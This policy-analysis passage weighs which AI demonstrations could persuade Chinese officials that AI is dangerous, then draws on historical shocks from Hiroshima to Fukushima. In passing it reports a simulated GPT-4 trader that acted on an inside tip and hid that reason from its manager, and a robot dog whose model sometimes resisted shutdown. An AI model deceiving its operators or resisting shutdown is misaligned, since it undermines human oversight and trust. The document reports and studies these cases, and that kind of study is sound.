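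Other robot tests show misuse. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes how researchers used text alone to get AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things. A regulator would probably respond to this kind of misuse with a product standard.

### Laboratories that run themselves

An automated laboratory would be a better test of the idea, common among Chinese scientists, that AI must learn from the physical world before it becomes very capable. In such a laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one.

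In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Chemists at other universities re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Interpreting a physical product can evidently take as much expertise as interpreting a computer log. The same year, scientists at the University of Science and Technology of China reported that their robot chemist had made an oxygen-producing catalyst from Martian meteorites, after its software had searched more than three million possible formulas.

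China's leaders have therefore had a domestic example for three years. It was a scientific achievement and looked like one, and there is no sign that it frightened them.

A more convincing version would let Chinese chemists choose a harmless goal that no one else knew in advance, then compare how long an AI system and their own staff took to reach it. If the system did a year's work in a week, the official who expects robotics to hold AI back for decades would have to reconsider.

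The same laboratory could test for disobedience without any dangerous material. The chemists could forbid the system from using one instrument, make the goal very hard to reach without it, and see what the system did. Nobody seems to have run this test for an audience of officials. To rule out a malfunction, the chemists would need a record of the system's commands as well as a view of the robot arm.

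### Answers that are easy to check

Some mathematical results can be checked without trusting the person who presents them. For example, 3233 is the product of two primes (numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves). Someone looking for those primes can divide 3233 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, and will succeed on the sixteenth attempt, with 53. Checking the answer takes only one multiplication, 61 × 53 = 3233.

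The gap in difficulty between finding a number's prime factors and checking them grows enormously with the size of the number. A 270-digit number may be the product of two 135-digit primes, and there are more than 10<sup>130</sup> primes up to that size to try. Better methods avoid nearly all of that work but still need a great deal of computing, while a laptop can check the answer almost instantly by multiplying the two primes.

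RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on this gap. Anyone may know the large number, but only someone who knows its two prime factors can read the messages. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge, and by the summer of 2026 nobody had factored another in six years.

Early in September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online and said that it "divides RSA-260". Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, notes that anyone could confirm this with a single division. The division does not show how the number was found, and reports differed on whether AI had helped. Lu joked that he had used pencil and paper. Hall thought that AI had apparently played no part, but the headline of kjfriedo's Slovak report, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*,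 credits graphics chips and AI agents.

On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a larger number from the list with Claude and published the two factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). The factors end in 919 and 489. Multiplying those endings gives 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391, so a reader can check a small part of the result by hand.

To help factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number, Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics chips, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. The job took ten days and about 30 years of chip time, or roughly 1,100 chips running at once. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes the achievement as coordinating computing capacity, without a new algorithm. The keys that protect real messages are usually at least 2,048 bits long, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored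 With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged that ordinary computers still could not factor a 2,048-bit number.

So the 2026 factoring records are only modest evidence that AI is powerful. The factors prove that someone factored the number, but an official could reasonably attribute the result mostly to the chips. A Chinese company with a thousand chips and a good model could probably do the same.

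A live challenge would be stronger. Chinese engineers would multiply two secret primes and hand over only the product. If the other side returned the correct primes, the engineers would know that it could factor numbers of that size, but they would learn nothing about the method. A hacking demonstration, by contrast, can reveal the technique.

Yet the challenge becomes impressive only at the sizes that protect real secrets. If it succeeded at those sizes, Beijing would learn that Americans might be reading its messages. China would change its encryption and treat the demonstration as a threat. American intelligence agencies would also have an obvious reason to forbid it.

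### A proof that a computer can check

Proving a theorem is a demonstration that doesn't threaten anyone's communications. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

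The proof is too long for any person to read, and no one needs to read it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers certified the proof within about a day.

1. They confirmed that the proof was about the right statement. Experts had already vetted a version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
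2. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and got the same file.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge had proved with the vetted statement and found that they matched.
4. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The volunteers ran the last step on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered. That precaution would matter to a Chinese security official with a file from an American company. A ministry could repeat the whole procedure on computers with no outside connection. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the full proof. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with the help of Anthropic's coding tool, but a skeptic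 could run them without it.

As evidence for Beijing, the proof has several advantages over a hack. The method is public, no victim has to admit to a breach, and no later patch can undo the result. The proof is also much harder to attribute to a secret team of people than a break-in would be, because the world's best mathematicians had tried and failed to find one for more than 150 years.

The proof also bears on the argument about embodied AI, because Claude helped to solve the problem without a body. At least in mathematics, AI does not need to learn from the physical world before it can do what no expert has done. A Chinese roboticist might reply that mathematics involves only symbols, and that skill in it need not carry over to factories or battlefields. Proving more theorems would not settle how far such abilities generalise.

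Chinese scientists can repeat the check, but they may not be able to repeat the discovery without a comparable model. They also cannot tell from the finished proof how much Alpöge contributed. To see what a model can do without such help, Chinese mathematicians could pick an open problem themselves and watch a model work on it. If it produced a proof, they could use Lean to check it.

All of this supports only the claim that AI is powerful. AlphaGo's victories were just as easy to verify, and China responded by investing in AI. A leader who learns that an American model has solved the most famous problem in mathematics may well want a Chinese model that can do the same.

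Loss of control has no equally simple check. A proof can be checked without knowing where it came from, but whether a model disobeyed depends entirely on the history of the incident, including what its operators told it and which tools they gave it. Officials would need the complete record or, better, a test they had run themselves.

### Results that nobody will publish

The companies are withholding some of their most alarming findings. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the public faced no immediate threat. They had reported the weaknesses to the American government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish the methods.

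The companies have good reasons for this secrecy, but it leaves a Chinese official with little to test. The most persuasive part of the announcement is that both companies are bringing forward the move of their own systems to newer cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. They would hardly take on that work to support a false alarm. The official also learns that Washington knows about weaknesses that Beijing may not. That seems more likely to prompt a crash programme to find them than interest in joint limits.

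In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could help. This cryptographic method lets one side convince another that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. Researchers from Google, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation used one in 2026 after finding a way for a future quantum computer to break a common type of encryption with fewer resources. As realmscape explains in *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"*, they proved that they had the design without publishing it.

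Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the secrecy backfired. In April, the security company Trail of Bits announced in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that it had beaten Google's proof. A proof of this kind guarantees only that a program ran correctly on hidden information. If the program contains a mistake, someone may be able to produce a valid proof without having the result. Chinese cryptographers would therefore have to examine the program as closely as the proof, and their superiors would have to trust their judgment on a very technical question.

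Anthropic took a more traditional approach with its findings on lattice cryptography, which underlies several of the newer standards. It shared them with outside specialists on 16 November, and two weeks later the specialists published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They concluded that, against the American standards, the new attack needed vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, as well as a large quantum computer, though they expected others to improve it. Their review made the finding more believable, though less frightening. Anthropic has put the results online, so Chinese cryptographers can review them too.

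### Demonstrations made for officials

Only a few groups have built demonstrations with governments in mind. At the British AI safety summit in November 2023, Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, showed GPT-4 working as a trader for an imaginary firm. The model received an inside tip, traded on it even though the firm's management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

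Here the system acted against its operators' wishes, which few of the physical demonstrations show. But Apollo had put the model under heavy pressure to make money, and the firm, the manager and the trades were all simulated. A sceptic could say that Apollo had designed the scenario to make the model misbehave. China sent a vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, to the summit. It isn't publicly known whether Wu saw the demonstration or what he thought of it.

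CivAI, an American non-profit, builds interactive programs that let officials experience AI misuse for themselves, such as deepfakes or phishing emails. They are cheap to translate and work well on people who have never used the technology. In Beijing they would mostly confirm what the security services already believe, since Chen Yixin, the state security minister, included deepfakes in the first of the six risks he listed.

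Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for a demonstration aimed at China's leaders. Proposals for work with Beijing usually concern what the two sides should discuss. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 documents from the two countries' governments and companies and found common ground on several risks, including poor reliability and a lack of transparency. The documents were collected in April 2024, so the comparison does not cover later changes in Chinese policy.

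Their findings suggest that an American team demonstrating a model that ignores a limit could present it as an unreliable machine. Chinese engineers could then take an interest without accepting a theory about superintelligence. But engineers fix unreliable machines, so to make the larger point that advanced AI is dangerous, the team would have to show that the usual fixes had failed, ideally after Chinese engineers had tried their own.

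### Staging one for Beijing

A live demonstration can also fail. A robot may fall over, an experiment may go wrong, or a model that misbehaved in testing may behave perfectly in front of an official. An official who has watched a failed demonstration may be harder to persuade than one who has seen none. Repeated trials with published success rates would be safer than a single demonstration.

The law limits what visitors can bring. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even if that person receives no equipment, and China has drafted controls on AI technologies. A demonstration built from public models and ordinary equipment would avoid most of these restrictions. It would also look less like a threat, especially if Chinese scientists ran a Chinese model in their own laboratory on a harmless task.

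The table compares the candidates. None of them directly supports the claim that a superintelligence could escape any government.

| Demonstration | Form | What people observed | Claim it supports | Could Chinese scientists repeat it? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-designed phages | Physical | 16 working viruses from nearly 300 designs | Powerful, with a hint of misuse | Yes | A more frightening version would be dangerous and perhaps illegal |
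| DNA screening test | Software | Thousands of altered sequences passed; repaired software caught 97% of the most dangerous | Misuse | Yes, on Chinese screening software | The repair makes the problem look solved |
| Novice laboratory trial | Physical | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | Misuse, very weakly | Yes, over several months | A strong result would mean having taught dangerous skills |
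| Palisade Research's robot dog | Physical, with simulated trials | The model sometimes resisted shutdown | Acts against operators | Yes | Ambiguous instructions may explain it |
| Automated laboratories | Physical | A-Lab reported 41 of 58 compounds in 17 days; critics said none was new | Powerful | Yes, China has its own | Results need expert interpretation |
| Factoring of RSA-896 | Software | Two 135-digit factors after ten days | Powerful, modestly | Yes | The chips may deserve the credit, and larger numbers would look like a threat |
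| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Software | Independent checkers accepted all 17 million lines | Powerful | The check, yes; the discovery, only with a comparable model | May encourage a race |
| Withheld cryptographic weaknesses | Software | An announcement without methods | Powerful and open to misuse | No | Looks like an American advantage |
| Apollo Research's simulated trader | Software | The model used an inside tip and hid it | Acts against operators | Yes | The testers set up the pressure |
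| CivAI's interactive tools | Software | Officials try deepfakes and phishing themselves | Misuse | Yes | Beijing already believes it |

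## Whether past demonstrations of danger led governments to hold back

An official convinced by a demonstration that a technology is dangerous may still decide to build more of it. AlphaGo's victories at Go, for example, helped bring about an investment plan. Governments have also faced much more frightening evidence than AlphaGo, some of it staged for them and some of it accidental.

### The proposal to show the atomic bomb first

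In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists in the American bomb project proposed in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that the United States demonstrate the weapon before using it in war. Representatives of all the United Nations would watch an explosion in a desert or on a barren island. The United States would then offer to give up the bomb if other countries would help supervise a ban. The scientists thought that only mistrust stood in the way of an agreement, and that destroying a Japanese city without warning would make it much worse.

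Franck and colleagues warned that a first demonstration of the bomb without an agreement immediately afterwards would mean "a flying start of an unlimited armaments race". They advised anyone who doubted that an agreement was possible to delay the first explosion, reasoning that other countries would be more reluctant to join the race while unsure whether a bomb would work.

The US government had already considered a demonstration for a different purpose, to make Japan surrender. The physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested one on 31 May to the committee advising President Truman on the bomb. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* lists the objections that the bomb might fail to explode, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners to the site, and that the weapon would lose its shock value.

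Lawrence and three other scientific advisers looked at the question again after the Franck report. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", but they recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and asking how they might cooperate. The Interim Committee decided only that Truman should mention a new kind of weapon to the Soviet Union at the Potsdam conference.

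These objections were about Japan and don't address the Franck scientists' argument about the Soviet Union. Nobody knows whether an explosion on an island, together with an offer to disarm, would have led to a treaty.

### Hiroshima and Stalin's bomb programme

The Soviet leadership had good written evidence about the atomic bomb long before Hiroshima. In October 1941 a spy passed Moscow a British report explaining that a bomb was possible. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that Moscow did nothing with it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942. As late as May 1945, the project's leaders were asking for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory.

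On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an order expanding the Soviet atomic bomb project (Soviet State Defense Committee, 1945). It put a new committee under Beria in charge of uranium mining, research and factory construction. Beria also had to organize more spying on foreign bomb programmes. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, according to Holloway, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

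The Soviet bomb program is probably the best historical evidence that leaders respond more to physical effects than to documents. The Soviet government at first took no action on an accurate report, then set up a small laboratory. It started a national effort within two weeks of the destruction of Hiroshima. The end of the war in Europe explains part of the difference, since Stalin could now spare the people.

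Soviet officials also wanted to see the damage for themselves. The Soviet Embassy's *Atomic Bomb* (1945) describes how three of its staff in Japan, who did not trust the press reports, travelled to Hiroshima and Nagasaki in September. At Hiroshima they found a scorched plain with the shells of 15 to 20 concrete buildings. The three men, a journalist, a former acting military attaché and a naval employee, had trouble working out what had happened. Some trees were burnt and others were not, so they guessed that the bomb had released its energy in beams. A Japanese doctor told them that three bombs had come down by parachute and that two had failed to explode.

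Stalin became harder to deal with after Hiroshima, rather than more willing to accept limits. Holloway says in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin saw the bombing as an attempt to intimidate him into concessions over Europe. He resisted because he thought any concession would look like weakness and lead to demands for more.

Stalin would probably have built an atomic bomb even without proof that it worked, since he already had capable physicists and a project, but the proof made him build it much faster. A demonstration of what the best American AI system can do might likewise lead China's leaders to speed up their own AI development, especially if they think the Americans mean it as a threat.

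### What the Soviet observers concluded at Bikini

In July 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific while Soviet observers watched. The navy wanted to learn what the bomb did to ships, but Truman also hoped it would influence Moscow. According to *Bridge of Spies*, he said that if Stalin "and his boys" could see one, "there wouldn't be any question about another war".

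The National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016) reports that the United States invited two observers from each of eleven countries to watch its atomic tests, including the Soviet Union and China, then under the Nationalist government. These countries were discussing international control of atomic energy at the United Nations. Some American critics feared that a display of atomic power would damage those talks, and Truman postponed the first test because of the negotiations.

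The first bomb missed its target and sank only five of the more than 90 ships in the lagoon. Reporters watching from 20 miles away treated it as almost a dud. One of the Soviet observers was Semyon Alexandrov, who was in charge of uranium for his country's bomb project. He pointed at the cloud, shrugged and said "Not so much", Time's *Test for Mankind* reported.

The second bomb, which exploded under water, sank nine ships and covered the rest in radioactive spray that would have killed their crews. All the pigs that the navy had left on board died within a month. But most of the ships were still afloat, and only instruments could detect the radiation. A physical demonstration can therefore make a danger look smaller than it is, because anyone who judged this bomb by the number of sunken ships would have badly underestimated it.

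On the night after the second test, Alexandrov told Paul Galtsoff, an American government biologist who spoke Russian, that the tests were a show to frighten the Soviets, that they had failed, and that his country was not afraid. The account is in *Interview with Dr Paul S Galtsoff* (1946), a declassified summary that includes notes from Galtsoff's diary. Alexandrov also said the Soviet Union would never accept the American plan for international control, because the Americans would keep their factories and experience while other countries had neither. Chinese critics made a similar complaint in 2026 about Amodei's call for a slowdown.

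Galtsoff suspected that Alexandrov was bluffing in the hope that his remarks would reach Washington. The 110-page report by the other official observer, the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov, would be a better guide to what Moscow learned. Wellerstein (2016), in *Operation Crossroads at 70*, found that the report went to Beria, who summarized it for Stalin. Russia has not released the full report.

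The American tests at Bikini gave the Soviet bomb programme some useful experience. Wellerstein writes that Soviet planners cited Meshcheryakov's time at Bikini as a qualification when they prepared their own first test. According to *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* in Invention & Technology, when the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949, Beria telephoned a man who had watched the American tests and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?"

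The American board that evaluated the damage from the tests for the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want to hold back either. It recommended that the United States keep its nuclear superiority, and it wanted Congress to let the president wage preventive war on hostile countries that were acquiring the bomb.

### A computer attack that destroyed a generator

The 2007 Aurora test is the closest precedent for the kind of demonstration people now imagine giving China's leaders. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory used a simulated cyberattack to wreck a large generator in front of officials. They ran the test because people had been reluctant to believe that a cyberattack could damage equipment, according to Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed*.

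A generator has to turn in step with the alternating current on the grid. In an Aurora attack, an attacker opens the circuit breaker between the two, lets them drift out of step for a moment, then closes the breaker again. The grid then pulls the generator back into step with enough force to break it.

Wired reported that the audience included officials from the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, executives from a few electricity companies, and staff of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the grid. A video made for senior policymakers soon leaked. Schneier's *Staged Attack Causes Generator to Self-Destruct* quotes a news report that describes the machine shuddering and smoking as pieces flew off.

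Some people still denied that such damage was possible, but the officials who believed it also achieved little. NERC sent the industry an advisory in June 2007. SC Magazine's *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw* reports that Jim Langevin, a member of Congress, said a year later that he could hardly imagine a "more disorganized, ineffective response" to a national security problem. NERC's expert told the magazine that the first advisory had caused confusion because NERC did not yet have all the engineering details. Companies that withhold the details of an AI danger could cause the same confusion.

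In October 2010, NERC issued a fuller recommendation and asked companies to report their progress every six months (NERC 2010), but it could not punish them for doing nothing. The federal energy regulator asked Congress for power to impose mandatory measures, largely because it considered the voluntary response to Aurora inadequate, according to Defense Daily's *FERC Seeks New Cyber Security Authority; Cites Industry Lapse*.

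The repair was cheap. In 2013, six years after the test, Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don't) About the AURORA Vulnerability* put the price of a protective device at less than a few thousand dollars and found only two companies with a programme to install them. The four people who wrote it were working on those programmes, so they were not neutral. Utility Dive reports that companies turned down even free devices from the Defense Department because installing one would have marked a site as "critical" and exposed it to audits.

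Most of the industry did not act on Aurora, even though it had a visible result, a domestic audience and an inexpensive remedy. The officials who watched the generator break could not order private companies to act. Beijing would have less trouble giving such orders, because the Chinese state owns the main grid companies. But a Chinese laboratory or provincial government might also avoid reporting a dangerous AI system if the report would bring inspectors.

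### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini. It yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

The accident caused an outcry that the staged tests of 1946 had not. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within weeks, and tens of millions of people in Japan signed petitions. Scientists later found radioactive strontium from the tests in milk and children's teeth, which gave parents in the testing countries reason to worry too.

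After the Castle Bravo test in 1954, a test ban treaty still took nine years. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961 and exploded the largest bomb ever built. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the two sides close to war. The following August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The missile crisis and years of negotiation probably contributed as much to the treaty as Castle Bravo did.

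The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. It removed most of the fallout that had frightened the public but did little to limit the weapons themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. A government frightened by an AI accident could similarly ban whatever caused the visible harm and go on building more capable systems.

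China called the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty a fraud by countries that already had the bomb and wanted to keep it from others. It tested its own first bomb in October 1964 and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

### The ozone hole

Governments acted to protect the ozone layer before anyone could identify a person harmed by its thinning. In 1974 two chemists calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third since the 1970s. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, committing to halve their use of the main CFCs.

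The evidence consisted of instrument readings and calculations, although satellite maps made the ozone hole easier to picture. Scientists had not yet finished proving that CFCs caused the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The aircraft measurements that largely settled the question came out just afterward.

Few companies made CFCs, and substitutes were feasible. DuPont, the largest producer, publicly supported international limits in 1986. Limiting CFCs was therefore much easier than limiting AI would be, because no substitute for AI offers the same profits or military advantages.

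China joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol in 1991, after rich countries had agreed to a fund that would help poorer ones pay to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Outsiders could also check China's compliance by sampling the air, a method that cannot detect a secret AI training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China using air measurements from South Korea and Japan. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

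### How China reacted to three shocks

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. People in China saw the explosions on television and bought up salt because they thought its iodine would protect them. Five days after the earthquake, China's State Council stopped approving new nuclear plants and ordered inspections of existing ones.

The freeze was a real act of restraint, since China was building more reactors than any other country at the time, and China acted without waiting for an agreement with Washington. But work continued on most of the reactors already under construction, and the freeze lasted only 19 months. When the State Council lifted it in October 2012, it allowed a small number of new projects on the coast and none inland. By the early 2020s China was approving about ten reactors a year, though still none at inland sites.

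Four months after Fukushima, a high-speed train ran into another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Investigators blamed badly designed signalling equipment that had failed after a lightning strike. Workers buried part of the wreckage at the scene, and millions of angry posts appeared on Weibo, a Chinese social network. In August the State Council ordered new lines to open at lower speeds and suspended approvals for new railway projects.

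The crash was only part of the reason the trains slowed down. The corrupt railway minister who had pushed for speed lost his job in February, and in April, three months before the crash, the ministry announced that the fastest trains would slow from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour. The slowdown lasted until September 2017, when trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350. The network grew quickly throughout that period.

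In the third case, the scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. There had been no accident, and the twins had no visible injury. The evidence consisted of his statements and DNA data. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work within about a day, and the government suspended it within the week. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo.

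The gene-editing case suggests that data can lead to firm rules in China when Chinese scientists agree about the danger. It also happened under Xi, whereas Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao were in charge in 2011. But the law bans only a single use of gene editing that very few people wanted, and China continued to invest heavily in the technology for medicine and crops.

### What separates the limits from the races

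The table compares what people could see in each case with what restraint would have cost those who had to act.

| Case | Harm people could see | Cost of holding back | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | A destroyed city | Leaving a rival with the only bombs | A Soviet crash programme |
| Bikini, 1946 | Sunken ships, but not the radiation | Leaving a rival with the only bombs | A Soviet bomb in 1949 |
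| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Sick fishermen and islanders | Testing underground instead | A partial ban after nine years |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | None, only measurements | Replacing a few chemicals | A treaty after two years |
| Aurora, 2007 | A wrecked generator | A cheap device, plus audits | Very little |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Explosions and mass evacuation | Delays to new power stations | A 19-month freeze in China |
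| Wenzhou, 2011 | 40 deaths | Slower trains | Lower speeds for about six years |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | None, only data | Giving up a use few people wanted | A criminal ban in China |

Visible harm is a poor predictor of restraint. The greatest visible harm was at Hiroshima, and an arms race followed, while concerns about ozone depletion and gene editing led to lasting rules without such harm. A worried public at home seems to help. Chinese leaders had to answer to angry passengers after the Wenzhou train crash, but Stalin faced no such pressure after Hiroshima. The cost of the remedy fits the outcomes best, provided that it includes indirect costs such as the audits that American electricity companies wanted to avoid.

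In the three Chinese cases, restraint also gave no rival a serious advantage. Japan, for example, gained nothing when China paused its reactors. Slowing AI would be expensive, and many Chinese officials would expect the United States to use the time to pull ahead, which would put them in a position closer to Stalin's in 1945 than to that of the diplomats who negotiated the Montreal Protocol.

Less demanding measures have better precedents. China could require laboratories to report dangerous incidents, test models before release, or keep AI agents away from power stations without giving up much. A shock that led to such rules would be useful, but the rules would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

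### Whether a warning shot would change much

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that governments would not coordinate on AI after a disaster, because they had failed to coordinate on a much easier problem after Covid-19. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Only a few researchers wanted to do this work, often with public money, whereas huge economic forces favour AI.

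*Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, published by Geopolitechs in May 2026, takes the opposite view. It argues that rules for new technologies have often come from shocks more than from years of abstract debate. Its examples include the test ban and the agreements on reporting nuclear accidents that followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. It suggests that Mythos might be starting to have a similar effect.

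Chernobyl is a good example, because countries adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook data, does not work as an example. Geopolitechs credits it with giving Europe's data protection law enormous momentum, but the European Union adopted the law in April 2016, and the scandal broke in March 2018.

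The pandemic example has weaknesses too. In 2014 the American government paused funding for some gain-of-function research after accidents in its own laboratories, though none had started an outbreak. In May 2025 Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and several other countries, and a pause at home until new rules were ready. These steps fall far short of the global ban that Soares had in mind, but they are still restrictions. China passed a biosecurity law in October 2020. Legislators had received the first draft before the pandemic began, so the pandemic seems to have sped up existing work.

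People who replied to Soares cited other cases in which governments had acted decisively, including the repair of computers before the year 2000, the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the American programme that secured Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. One commenter argued that how governments respond depends on whether the danger could affect decision-makers personally, whether the harm is sudden, and whether officials already have options to choose from. Another commenter, defending Soares, replied that AI would require governments to do better than any government ever has.

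Much of the dispute is therefore about how large a response to expect. A shock can plausibly lead to a notification agreement or a new testing rule, and Soares could accept that and still doubt that a shock would stop a profitable technology worldwide. The events of 2026 fit both views. Governments announced dialogues and "joint guardrails" after the alarm over Mythos and the break-ins, but neither Washington nor Beijing agreed to slow down.

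*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a warning shot works on people who have already thought about what such an event would mean, and that several have failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. The ozone hole fits this account, since chemists had explained the danger to the ozone layer eleven years before the hole's discovery was published. The argument suggests that in China, the work Chinese scientists do before an incident may matter more than how dramatic the incident is.

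### Why the famous cases may mislead

People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked, so it can't show how often frightening events lead to restraint. That would require a list of all such events, including those that changed nothing, and no such list seems to exist. One forgotten case is the collapse of the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in central China in August 1975. The floods and the famine and disease that followed killed tens of thousands of people, and by some estimates more than 200,000. The government kept the death toll secret for decades and went on building large dams.

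That disaster was physical, domestic and far deadlier than the 2011 Wenzhou train crash. Most of China never heard about it, while news of the crash spread widely on Weibo within hours. If that difference mattered, a private demonstration for a few leaders would lack the public pressure that helped in 2011.

The list of famous cases also leaves out quiet successes. When officials act on a warning and nothing goes wrong, people may decide that the danger was never real, as many did after the year 2000 passed without serious computer failures.
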